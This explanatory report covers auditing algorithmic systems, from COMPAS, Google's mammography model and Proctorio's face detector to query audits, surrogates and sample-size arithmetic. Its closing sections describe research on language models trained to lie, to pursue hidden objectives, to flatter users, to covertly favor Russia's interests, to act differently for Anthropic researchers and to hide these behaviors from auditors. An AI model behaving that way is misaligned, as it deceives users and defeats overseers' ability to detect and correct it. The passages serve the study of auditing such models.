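Even the number of inputs was disputed. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected to a 2018 article that described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, and said that most of those items assess a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues put the number of inputs to the violence score at up to 26. Researchers spent years on questions that the company could have answered by publishing the correct equation.

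Jackson and Mendoza pointed out that every agency using COMPAS can see its variables and scoring process, but the people it scores cannot. Glenn Rodríguez noticed an error on his COMPAS form only after a parole board had turned him down, and he couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the error had affected his score. Rudin and colleagues found people with long or serious criminal records and the lowest possible score, but couldn't tell whether the cause was a typing error, missing records or the formula itself.

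In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores but required any report containing them to include warnings. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) quotes these warnings. One is that the company behind COMPAS has used its proprietary rights to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors. Another is that nobody had yet completed a study of how well COMPAS works for people in Wisconsin. The state could have done that study without the formula, by comparing scores with later arrests as ProPublica did in Florida.

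### Google's mammography model

COMPAS is a fairly simple formula that a company kept secret. A modern image-recognition system is much harder to reproduce, even when its developers publish a detailed description. In 2020 a team led by Google researchers reported in *Nature* that its AI for breast cancer screening outperformed radiologists in some settings. The system combined three neural networks, one each for lesions, breasts and whole cases.

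In *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (2020), Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues objected that other scientists could not check or build on the work. The developers had not released their training code, which they said depended too heavily on Google's internal tools, infrastructure and hardware, but they claimed that their written description was detailed enough for others to replicate the system with public software. The critics checked the description for six basic settings for each of the three networks, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Of the 16 entries that applied, eight were missing and one was unclear. The developers had also left out the settings for augmentation, which can affect performance considerably. Augmentation makes random changes to training images so that the model sees more variety.

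The critics accepted that privacy might prevent the developers from sharing the scans, which came from two licensed datasets. In that case, they wanted the developers to publish the model's predictions with the correct labels and let a few trained independent investigators see the data.

The developers gave a different answer for each ingredient:

- They supplied the missing settings and more detail on augmentation in an addendum to the original article.
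- They said that any researcher could apply for access to the larger dataset, OPTIMAM, and that another group had already published results based on it. The other dataset, from the United States, was not theirs to share.
- They kept the code private. Much of the system built on software that Google had already released, and they said the rest mainly moved data around and coordinated Google's computers, so it had little scientific value for anyone else.
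- They declined to release the trained model. Regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, so people might misuse an unapproved version. Attackers might also be able to extract information about patients from the weights. The developers added that medical technology has to remain commercially sustainable.

The addendum was an improvement, but it came only because outsiders had complained. With it, a well-funded team with access to OPTIMAM could have trained a similar system, but not the same one, because the team would still have lacked the American scans and part of the code.

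The developers' best argument was patient privacy, but it applies less to a file of predictions and labels with no images or names. Anyone could have used such a file to recalculate the accuracy figures in the article. The developers didn't address that suggestion in their reply, though it was the easiest of the critics' requests to meet and the most useful for checking whether the system worked.

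### The same data can produce different models

Even if a vendor handed over all its data, labels, cleaning rules, code and settings, the auditor could train a model that was just as accurate as the original but made different decisions about many individuals. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

Two résumé screeners can each make the right decision on 80 of the same 100 applicants and still disagree about some of them. Because each decision is either "advance" or "reject", the screeners disagree when only one of them is wrong. The less their errors overlap, the more often they disagree.

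| | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Share of applicants on whom they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both make the same 20 errors | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| Their errors are unrelated | 64 | 32 | 4 | 32% |
| They share no errors | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% |

Two models that are each 80% accurate can disagree on up to 40% of cases. The maximum is twice the error rate, so two models with 95% accuracy can still disagree on 10%. Two models from the same pipeline usually disagree far less than the maximum, because some applicants are hard for any model to judge and both models get them wrong. Researchers can measure the actual disagreement rate by training replicas, but they need the pipeline or a good substitute for it.

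Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal fairness either. One screener's 20 errors could fall mostly on women and the other's mostly on men. Cen and Alur write that models trained on the same data may differ substantially in accuracy, fairness and robustness, which is how well a model performs on unusual or altered inputs. An auditor therefore couldn't prove whether the original model was biased by testing a rebuilt one.

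One reason for the differences is underspecification, meaning that the data don't contain enough information to single out one model. Suppose that in the training data, every applicant with a statistics degree also listed the programming language R, and nobody else did. A model could rely on the degree or on R and fit the data equally well. The random starting weights might determine which one it uses, and no test on similar data would reveal the choice. The choice would matter only when someone applied who had taught themselves R instead of getting the degree.

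Saving the seed removes that source of randomness, but others remain. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The chips that train large models split each sum into many parts, which may not finish in the same order every time. Real chips keep more digits, so each difference is tiny, but it affects the next adjustment of the weights, and training takes a great many adjustments. Developers can force a fixed order, which usually slows training somewhat, but an auditor would still need matching hardware and software to get the same result.

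Retraining could help a worker who sues under Title VII find an alternative with less adverse impact, even if it doesn't reproduce the original model. If a pipeline can produce many equally accurate models, some may have smaller gaps between groups, and an expert able to run it several times could look for one.

### What the training data alone can prove

Cen and Alur examine what an auditor could learn from the training data alone. The data might contain very few women, or come from a population quite unlike the people the system now judges. Either would be a good reason to suspect a problem and test for it, but would not prove that the finished model has one, because its behavior also depends on everything the developers did next. For the same reason, they doubt that strict rules about training data would have the intended effect, since a developer could follow them and still produce a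 bad model.

An auditor could use the training data to establish facts about the data itself, for example that a company used people's records without permission, that the labels were billing codes, or that supposedly new test cases had been in the training set. The last finding would bear directly on whether the system works, because it would invalidate the vendor's test results.

### Training-data summaries in California and the EU

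Two laws now require some developers to publish information about their training data. California's Training Data Transparency Act, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" covering twelve categories, including the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned the data, and whether the data include personal, copyrighted or synthetic material. The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

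Orr finds the first disclosures vague. OpenAI's, for example, lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labelers. That description would fit many language models, and copyright holders can't tell from it whether their work is included. Copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to reveal as little as possible. The AI developer xAI challenged the California law, arguing that it forces the company to disclose trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

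Better compliance would help people who want to know where the data came from, but it would not make rebuilding possible. Both laws require a description of the data, but rebuilding the model requires the data itself. A summary of the cleaning process may show that the developer filtered out some web pages, but not give the rules precisely enough for anyone to repeat the filtering. The summaries also don't provide the code, the random seed or the computing power.

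Orr argues instead that even a complete list of a dataset's contents would not explain why the developer chose them, and considers those reasons essential for holding a company to account. An auditor testing whether a system works does not need the reasons, but the list would not help much either.

The laws also don't cover many of the systems that auditors most want to examine. They apply only to generative AI, which excludes conventional risk formulas such as COMPAS and the first version of Epic's sepsis model. If a vendor builds a résumé screener on a large language model, the public may get a summary of the text used to train that model, but not the vendor's prompt, the employer's cutoff or any record of how the applicants it selected later performed.

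## Stand-in models and synthetic data

An auditor who can't rebuild a model can examine something that resembles it. There are four common substitutes, and each relies on its own assumption:

- A replica is a new model that the auditor trains for the same task on similar data. The auditor assumes that the data, labels and settings are close enough to the vendor's.
- A surrogate is a model that the auditor trains to imitate the original's outputs. The assumption is that it imitates them well for every group of people.
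- An open-source component is published software that the vendor has built into its product. A test of the component applies to the product only if the product really uses that version and nothing else in the product changes the result.
- Synthetic data are artificial records that a program generates to resemble real ones, often because the real ones are private. The auditor assumes that the program has preserved the links between people's group, their other characteristics and their outcomes.

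These assumptions are hard to check in a real audit because the auditor doesn't have the original to compare with. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) therefore simulated audits of models they had trained themselves.

### Simulated audits with damaged data

They used two public datasets. One covers 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015, and the model predicted who would reoffend within three years. The other covers 221,702 low-income people in New York State, and the model predicted who had public health insurance. The models were right about 68% and 77% of people. Each was trained on 70% of the records, and the simulated auditor used the other 30% to measure the gap between racial groups. The auditor had one of three levels of access:

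- Only the totals for each group, showing how many predictions of each kind were right and wrong.
- Individual records and the model's predictions, which is roughly what ProPublica had for COMPAS.
- Individual records and outcomes, but no predictions and no way to query the model. This auditor knew the type of model and its settings, trained a replica on 70% of the audit records and measured the gap on the rest.

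Both original models had fairly small racial gaps, so the researchers also made high-gap versions by changing people's recorded race until 95% of those with a positive prediction belonged to the disadvantaged group. They then damaged the auditor's data in several ways. The table shows how often the estimated gap still fell within the 95% confidence interval calculated from the undamaged data and the original model. The figures are averages over both datasets, three measures of the gap, and the low-gap and high-gap versions.

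| What was wrong with the auditor's data | Using the original model | Using a replica |
|---|---|---|
| Only 30% of the audit sample left for measuring the gap | 68% | 69% |
| Only 3% left | 22% | 23% |
| The least important feature missing | 60% | 25% |
| The six least important features missing | 26% | 24% |
| 1% of key values missing, for the disadvantaged group only | 72% | 25% |
| 20% of key values missing, for the disadvantaged group only | 6% | 21% |
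| Synthetic records instead of real ones | 4–9% | 6–12% |

An estimate outside the interval can still correctly identify which group the model disadvantages, but estimates from small samples sometimes identified the wrong group. When the true gap was 7 percentage points, this happened in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500.

With the same number of test records, the replica did as well as the original. But training the replica uses up most of the records, so the auditor needs more of them. In the parole case, the auditor would need roughly 20,000 records, about 160% more than the original 7,750, for 90% of the estimates to fall within the interval.

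With only one feature or 1% of the values missing, the replica did much worse than the original. On average, about half of its low-gap estimates fell within the interval, but none of its high-gap estimates did, because they were all too low. With more data missing, the original was no longer clearly better. Zaccour and colleagues attribute the replica's larger errors to its smaller test sample, but a small sample would scatter estimates in both directions. Another possible cause is that the researchers made the high-gap versions by assigning race according to the original model's predictions. A retrained model's predictions would differ for some people, so it would show a smaller gap. If so, the table exaggerates the effect of missing data on replicas, but it also shows that a replica can miss a gap that depends on exactly whom the original selected.

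Adding noise for privacy did little harm to the totals when the samples were large. The researchers used differential privacy, which adds random amounts to published figures so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. A lower value of a setting called epsilon means more noise. At an epsilon of 0.5, their method changes each count by about two people on average, and with the full samples every estimate stayed within the interval. At 0.05, the average change is about 20 people, and 84% of estimates stayed within it. With only 1,000 people in the sample, that fell to 12%. An agency could therefore publish useful totals without exposing anyone's record, as long as the groups are large, but an auditor couldn't use those totals to find out why a gap exists.

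### When to trust a replica

Zaccour and colleagues consider a replica reliable if the auditor knows the original model's type and settings, has enough computing power, and has a large set of real records that match the original training data in structure and quality. The records must also include outcomes and which group each person belongs to. Otherwise, they expect the method to mislead auditors, and they would prefer that auditors get the original model's outputs.

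Few third-party auditors could meet those conditions. One of the paper's examples of a real replica comes from the non-profit La Quadrature du Net, which audited the French family allowance fund's fraud-detection algorithm in 2023. The group knew the model's objective function but had no labelled data and couldn't query the model, so it tested its copy on invented profiles of typical claimants.

The simulation also made it easier for the replica to match the original, because the vendor's and auditor's records were random parts of one dataset. A non-profit might have to use résumés from a different city or industry. *P2NIA* (2025) proves that, even with the original model, testing on the wrong population can produce an error as large as the biggest difference between the two populations in how common any type of person is. If that difference is 10 percentage points, the measured gap can be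 wrong by 10 points.

In a plain-language summary, *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), the same researchers advise taking a gap seriously even if the data are imperfect, because incomplete data tend to make gaps look smaller. The rule is reasonable, but their results include an exception. When the model treated the groups alike and values were missing only for the disadvantaged group, the auditor found a gap that didn't exist.

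### How synthetic data hide a gap

Suppose an employer interviews 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. A crude synthetic data generator that copies only the totals would create 100 men, 100 women and 90 interviews, split evenly between the sexes. The totals would be correct, but the gap of 30 percentage points between the interview rates of men and women would disappear.

Real generators also learn some of the links between columns. Zaccour and colleagues tested four, and three of them produced somewhat larger gaps for the high-gap versions. But no synthetic estimate for a high-gap version fell within the interval, and the synthetic data understated every real gap. The fourth, PrivBayes, indicated equal treatment regardless of the true gap. On one measure in the low-gap parole case, up to 84% of its estimates fell within the interval, presumably because the true gap was close to zero.

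Companies may prefer to share synthetic records because they protect privacy and still look like individual-level data. But an auditor who finds no gap between groups in these records has learned very little about whether the system is biased. The records are also of little use for testing whether the system works, because their outcomes are artificial too. For example, a generator can't supply the missing performance reviews of people an employer never hired.

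### Imitating COMPAS from its scores

A surrogate avoids some of these problems because the auditor trains it on the real system's outputs. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for auditors who have a file of past scores and outcomes but can't query the system, and applies it to ProPublica's COMPAS data.

The researchers trained two models on the same defendants. The mimic model learned to predict each person's COMPAS score, and the outcome model learned to predict whether the person reoffended. Both models calculated their predictions by adding separate contributions from age, number of earlier offences and other factors, so the researchers could subtract one model's contribution for, say, age 30 from the other's. If the mimic model adds more risk for that age than the outcome model does, COMPAS may be scoring people of that age higher than their rate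 of reoffending justifies.

The researchers first tried the method on systems with known inputs. One was a simple formula for predicting whether someone stopped by New York police had a weapon, which gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for signs of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The mimic model recovered those three weights and gave the other features zero weight. Another was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. They gave the mimic model 16 features, and it put no weight on the eight that the police said they didn't use, including race and sex.

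For COMPAS, the two models gave very similar results for the number of earlier offences but differed on race and sex. The mimic model assigned more risk to Black defendants and to women than the outcome model did, and less to White defendants and to men.

But the mimic model was a poor copy. Its typical error was about 2 points on the 1-to-10 scale, enough to turn a low-risk score of 4 into a medium-risk 6. More complex models did no better. Adding 3,000 people to the training data only reduced the error from 2.0 to 1.98, so a shortage of people wasn't the main problem.

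Tan and colleagues suspected that the data lacked some of the inputs to COMPAS, and they devised a test. If a missing feature affects both the score and actual reoffending, the mimic and outcome models should tend to make large errors about the same people. For COMPAS, the two models' errors had a small but clear correlation of 0.10 to 0.13, while for the other three systems studied it was close to zero. Rudin and colleagues later also concluded that inputs were missing, by counting questionnaire items.

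The study can't show that COMPAS uses race, because the effect of race in the mimic model may really be the effect of something missing from the data, such as unemployment. Past policing may also have biased the outcomes, as the researchers acknowledge. They could still list differences worth checking. The difference they list for women agrees with Rodà's finding that, among people COMPAS scored as higher risk, women reoffended less often than men. An auditor can calculate that from the real scores, without a mimic model.

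### Close copies that get the gap wrong

An auditor who can send a system unlimited inputs can imitate it much more closely. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), Liu and Yang gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the predictions of 32 models that estimated stroke patients' risk of death or disability. They had planted a flaw in 24 of the models, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor. The stand-in models GPT-6 Astra wrote accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the original models' predictions. It found the flaw every time in 23 of the 24 flawed models. However, its instructions named the kinds of problem to look for, and a script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws.

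A surrogate that closely matches a tool overall can still misrepresent how the tool treats different groups. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and a surrogate makes the same decisions except that it selects 10 more women. The surrogate agrees with the tool on 190 of 200 people, or 95%, but shows a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 20. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) proves that how well a surrogate preserves the gap depends more on differences in its faithfulness between groups than on its overall faithfulness. A company could exploit this by publishing a surrogate that looks faithful but is fairer than the real tool, a practice named in *Fairwashing* (2019).

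The auditor should therefore compare the surrogate with the original separately for each group, which takes a fair number of outputs. In *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), a surrogate for a hate-speech detector matched the detector's gap between groups only after about 500 to 750 queried examples.

### The face detector in Proctorio's software

Proctorio sells software that monitors students through their webcams during exams, and one of its first steps is to detect a face. Black students complained that it often couldn't find theirs. Motherboard's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces* reports that Satheesan, a student and software researcher, examined the code of Proctorio's browser extension in 2021. The face-detection files had the same names as files from OpenCV, a free software library. Satheesan ran both sets of models on the same faces and got identical results. Motherboard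 consulted a security researcher, who was able to repeat the analysis.

Satheesan then tested the models on nearly 11,000 faces from FairFace, a public collection of labeled images. The models failed to detect a face in 57% of the images labeled as including Black faces, 41% of those with Middle Eastern faces and 40% of those with white faces. The lowest failure rate for any group was 33%. If the product performed like this in exams, it would have a racial gap and would also be failing at its basic task for every group.

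Proctorio disputed that the tests showed how its product behaved, objecting to both the models and the images. When Motherboard asked in 2021 whether it used OpenCV's models or had adapted them, the company didn't give a direct answer. In 2023 it wrote in *Setting the Record Straight: OpenCV* that it shipped the default models alongside its own, which it had trained on webcam images, and that the models researchers had tested were not the ones in use. In *Setting the Record Straight: Fairface*, it objected that the test images included children, cartoons and partly hidden faces, and that none came from a webcam. It also said that outside auditors had found "no measurable bias".

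The choice of test images can change an audit's result. In *Watching the watchers* (2022), Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues studied Examplify, the exam software that most of the leading US law schools used. They identified its face-recognition component as a public model called face-api.js and tested it on four sets of images. On average, it failed to match two photos of the same person 11.47% of the time, but the rate ranged from 0.66% on one set to 22% on another. It failed more often for White people than for Black people on one set (1.1% against 0.57%) and less often on another (13% against 20%). An auditor who doesn't know which set most resembles the images taken during exams can't tell from these results which group the product disadvantages.

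Outsiders have a harder time determining which models Proctorio used. Satheesan showed that the extension contained OpenCV's models, but only someone with access to the running product could confirm that the decisions came from those models.

In a Dutch discrimination case, such evidence was enough to make a university defend itself, but it did not decide the outcome. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at VU Amsterdam, complained that Proctorio hadn't recognized her face. According to Ad Valvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights first issued an interim ruling based on general research showing that face recognition works less well for darker skin. The university responded with evidence about Pocornie's own logins. In October 2023 the institute ruled that the software had not discriminated against her, because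 her problems came from things like a poor internet connection and her glasses. Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws* says that she got into 14 of her 15 exams within a minute and the other after two. That is the company's account of one student, but it is hard to reconcile with a detector that misses 57% of Black faces, unless retries made up for the failures.

The digital rights group Bits of Freedom criticized the institute for considering only Pocornie's case and not whether the software discriminates in general. Her login times aren't enough to determine this, which would require the product's real outputs for many students. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* used such outputs, a proctoring program's flags for about 357 students, and found that the program flagged students with darker skin more often.

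### What a stand-in's accuracy proves

In the COMPAS study, the outcome model ranked pairs of defendants correctly about 74% of the time. ProPublica's figure for COMPAS itself was about 66%. The two calculations may not be strictly comparable, but the 74% figure measures the outcome model's performance, so an auditor could not use it as evidence that COMPAS works.

Even a very faithful surrogate helps to measure the original's accuracy only in cases where the auditor has outcomes but not the original's decisions, and the auditor then has to assume that it is as faithful there as in the cases where agreement was measured. Suppose that a surrogate makes the same decision as the original in 98 of 100 cases and is right in 90. One can be right and the other wrong only in the two cases where they disagree, so the original must be right in 88 to 92. But to measure the agreement, the auditor needs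 the original's decisions in those 100 cases, and could compare them directly with the outcomes.

A surrogate's faithfulness also doesn't show that the model is right. Liu and Yang took 601 unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra had found in the eight models without planted flaws and tested them on later patients. Only 11% held, compared with 6% for pairs of characteristics chosen at random. The surrogates had described the models accurately, including the noise the models had learned.

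An accurate replica proves that the outcome can be predicted from that kind of data, which answers a critic who says that nobody could predict it. It doesn't prove that the vendor built its own model well, because the auditor builds the replica without the vendor's mistakes. Someone replicating Epic's first sepsis model might well have left out the antibiotic orders that made the model look accurate, and so missed its main flaw.

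The same problem affects estimates of bias. A replica of the health care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have lacked most of the original's bias if the auditor had trained it to predict illness instead of cost. Still, imperfect data usually made a gap look too small in the simulations, so a large gap in a careful replica is a good reason to demand the system's real outputs. High accuracy in a replica could come from the auditor's better data or work, and a vendor with a bad product would have an incentive to cite it.

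## Testing the running system with queries

An auditor who can send inputs to the real system doesn't need a stand-in, because the answers come from the model people face. Cen and Alur point out that the auditor can test situations that haven't come up yet, even before the system goes into use, and can repeat the same test after the developer redesigns the model, as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form. Sometimes a subscription is enough to get access.

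### A query audit, step by step

Suppose a city runs an online tool that tells households whether they qualify for a rent subsidy. The rules are public, so a trained caseworker can work out the right answer for any household. A non-profit wants to know how often the tool tells households that qualify that they don't.

The non-profit starts by choosing cases, ideally a random sample of past applications. If the city won't share any, the non-profit can invent households based on an estimate of the applicants' mix of incomes and family sizes, but the result then depends on how accurate that estimate is.

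Next, the non-profit attaches the correct answer, or ground truth, to each case. Two caseworkers decide each case separately, before anyone has seen the tool's answer, and a third settles disagreements. If 2% of the caseworkers' final answers are wrong, the measured error rate can be off by as much as 2 percentage points, no matter how many cases the non-profit sends.

The non-profit then submits the cases through the same web page that residents use and records each input, answer and date. It submits some cases more than once because some systems give different answers to the same input.

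The non-profit needs a rule, written in advance, for scoring replies other than yes or no. If a tenth of the qualifying households get a reply telling them to phone the office, excluding those replies from the score could make the tool look better than it is. The non-profit then reports the error rate with a margin of error.

### How many cases an audit needs

The standard formula appears in MacEwan University's *Margin of Error and Sample Size Calculation for Proportion*:

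n = p × (1 − p) × (z ÷ E)²

Here n is the number of cases, p is the error rate, E is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The auditor doesn't know p before the test, so the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of 3 percentage points, n is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 ÷ 0.03)², or about 1,067.

Pollsters use the same kind of margin. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' association, gives the example of a governor with 58% approval in a survey. A margin of 3 points means the true figure is probably between 55% and 61%.

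| What the auditor wants | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| One error rate, within 3 points | 1,067 |
| One error rate, within 3 points, when it is probably about 10% | 384 |
| One error rate, within 1 point | 9,604 |
| The gap between two groups' error rates, within 3 points | 2,134 per group |
| An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points | About 4,360 per group |

Measuring the gap between two groups' error rates takes more cases than measuring a single rate, because both rates are uncertain. With 1,067 cases per group, each rate has a margin of error of 3 percentage points, but the gap has a margin of 3 × √2, or 4.2 points. To reduce that to 3 points, the auditor has to double each group to 2,134 cases, for a total of 4,268.

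Even then, the audit could easily miss a true gap of 3 points. About half of all samples would show a smaller gap, with a margin of error that includes zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends a power analysis, which means calculating beforehand how likely the test is to detect a difference of a given size. The last row of the table comes from such a calculation.

Only cases relevant to the question count toward these totals. If 30% of applicants qualify for the subsidy, the non-profit needs about 3,560 random applicants to get 1,067 who qualify. Describing the same 100 households in ten different ways also doesn't produce 1,000 independent cases, because a tool that misjudges a household under one description will probably misjudge it under another.

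The formula is unreliable for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual approximation when there are fewer than a few hundred cases, and gives the example of a public test with 20 questions. If a tool makes no mistakes in 20 cases, the formula gives a margin of zero, but a tool that is wrong 13% of the time would still achieve that result about one time in 16.

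People who compare AI models often leave out the margin of error. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for calculating it, reanalyzed a public ranking of models. A third of the gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

A margin of error also doesn't settle who should get the benefit of the doubt. Suppose the city promised that its tool would turn away at most 10% of qualifying households, and the audit finds 11% in 1,067 cases, with a range of about 9% to 13%. This evidence is too weak to prove either that the city broke its promise or that it kept it, so the outcome depends on whether the non-profit or the city has to prove its case. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption about whether the city complied to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on one side. Someone has to choose that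 assumption before the test. New York City's rules for hiring audits call for enough data to be "statistically significant" but don't specify which side has the burden of proof.

### Testing a score without knowing the right answer

Auditors can't check a hiring tool's answers against a rulebook, but they can test whether its outputs contradict each other, as well as submit absurd applications such as the restaurant worker's keyword-stuffed résumé. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of consistency test on Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer job applicants' personalities from their résumés or LinkedIn profiles.

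Humantic AI and Crystal both score four traits: dominance, influence, steadiness and a form of conscientiousness. Humantic AI also scores five others. Employers can rank applicants by how closely they match an ideal candidate. Humantic AI claimed an accuracy of 80% to 100% and Crystal claimed 80%, but neither published enough detail for anyone to check the figures. The company behind the four-trait test advises against using it to screen job applicants.

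Following the approach of Sloane and colleagues, the researchers looked for assumptions that the vendors themselves had to make, rather than trying to find out anyone's true personality. For example, both products let employers compare one applicant's résumé score with another's LinkedIn score, which makes sense only if the two sources give about the same result for the same person. Likewise, an applicant's score shouldn't change when their résumé is converted to another file format.

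They recruited 94 graduate students in technical fields at New York University, 89 of whom supplied résumés and 92 LinkedIn profiles. From November 2020 to September 2021, they submitted pairs of inputs that differed, as far as possible, in only one respect. For each trait, they calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if the students rank in the same order in both and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They took their standard from a psychometrics textbook, in which 0.90 is the bare minimum for tests used to make decisions about individuals and 0.95 is desirable.

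| What changed between the two inputs | Crystal: range across traits | Humantic AI: range across traits |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82–0.92 | 0.98–1.00 |
| A LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08–0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | 0.23–0.53 | 0.18–0.71 |
| Nothing, but a month passed | Identical scores | 0.96–1.00 |
| Seven to ten months of changes to the LinkedIn profile | 0.53–0.87 | 0.23–0.77 |

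Changing a résumé from plain text to PDF about doubled Crystal's steadiness score for some students and about halved it for others. The LinkedIn comparison for Humantic AI is, if anything, too favorable, because 57 of the 84 résumés contained some form of LinkedIn link. Among the 27 students whose résumés had no link, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.30.

The links matter because Humantic AI permanently connected the LinkedIn link and email address it found in a résumé. When the researchers then submitted a page containing only the email address, the system returned the same personality profile. Queries can therefore sometimes reveal why a system misbehaves, if the auditor notices something odd and designs an experiment to test it.

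The bottom row of the table is weaker evidence than the others, since the students may have changed their profiles substantially and the vendors may have updated their models. The file-format result for Crystal and the LinkedIn results for both products are much harder to explain away. If two scores put the same people in very different orders, they can't both be good measures of the same trait. The audit can't determine whether either score is good, but the vendors treated the two as interchangeable. Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product was a valid instrument for high-stakes decisions.

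A tool can produce stable scores that are worthless. For example, one that rated applicants by the number of letters in their surnames would get a perfect 1 on every row of the table. Stability tests can therefore show that a tool fails but not that it works. These tests also covered only one kind of applicant and products that are now five years old. The subscriptions cost only about $3,000 in total, and the researchers didn't need any performance reviews.

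### When more queries can replace more access

Companies often resist giving auditors access to a model's internals, so it would help to know which audits can do without it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by jointly varying how much of the model the auditor can see, how many queries they can make, and how much computing power they have.

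Their simulated auditor is a probe, a small neural network that the researchers trained to carry out the audit. At the lowest level of access, it sees only the model's final answer. At the next level, it also sees the raw score or probabilities behind the answer, and after that the model's hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output. The number of adjustable weights in the probe stands for computing power. The researchers trained probes for every combination of the three resources, 64 times each, and compared the results on three tasks:

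- Estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups.
- Detecting whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input.
- Detecting whether a language model's reply was a lie.

For the last two tasks, they measured success by the AUC, where chance gives 0.5.

| | Fairness gap | Swapped responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models |
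| Effect of more queries | Error fell by 4 to 10 points with larger probes | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | AUC rose by 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |
| Effect of a larger probe | Error fell by 2 to 10 points | Little, beyond the smallest probes | AUC rose by at most 0.035 with the most data |
| Effect of more access | Error fell by 1 to 3 points | AUC rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | AUC rose by 0.13 with the hidden layer nearest the output, and by 0.01 or less with each further layer |

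More queries and computing power were a good replacement for access when estimating the fairness gap. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone.

When responses were swapped, an auditor who saw only the final answers did no better than chance, because a plausible "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it. This held no matter how many queries or how large a probe the researchers allowed.

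Lie detection fell in between. With 3,000 conversations but no hidden layers, the average AUC was 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 that probes reached with only 100 conversations and one hidden layer. With 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer, the average was 0.98. More data could make up for the missing layers in only one of the four models, Mistral.

In all those lies, the model's instructions told it to deceive. On other kinds of lies, the average AUC of the best-equipped probes fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind it was close to chance. Extra data often made this worse, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the lies they trained on. An auditor looking for unfamiliar kinds of deception is unlikely to get an AUC near 0.98.

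Goyal and colleagues suggest that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose, so that a company unwilling to reveal its model's internals could offer more queries instead, where those would be enough. But their classifiers were tiny, with five inputs and artificial data, and the fairness probes were trained on more than a thousand models whose true gaps the researchers knew, whereas a real auditor has one model and doesn't know its gap.

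None of the three tasks measured functionality in general. The fairness result probably applies to error rates too, since an error rate is also an average over a model's outputs. But an auditor who measures errors needs to know the correct answer to every query, and the study didn't test what happens when correct answers are scarce.

### What queries miss

A sample large enough to measure a common error can easily miss a rare one. If an auditor sends n queries and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. After 1,067 queries without a failure, that upper limit is about 0.28%, or 2,800 failures in a million uses. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses, an auditor would need about 30,000 queries without a failure, and a correct answer to check each response against.

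Random sampling is especially poor at finding failures that depend on a trigger. Auditors can search for these directly, but they have to guess what the trigger might be.

Queries also seldom show why a system fails. Rhea and colleagues were lucky that Humantic AI's use of LinkedIn left such visible traces. The city's tool might wrongly reject large families because of a typing error in an income table or because its developers trained it on old decisions, and its answers could look the same either way.

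Hidden aims are even harder to detect with queries. A language model may have learned to pursue something other than what its developers wanted, yet behave normally in most conversations. In a 2025 experiment, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Goyal and colleagues note that the team that could only send queries failed, while access to the model's weights and training data made success possible for the other three.

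This result is often cited as evidence that auditors need to see inside a model, but it comes from one model and only one team without access. The more successful auditors could also use the training data, so the result doesn't show how much access to the weights alone helped.

A larger test had more mixed results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of an open language model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained it not to confess. One behavior had a trigger that random sampling would miss. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else.

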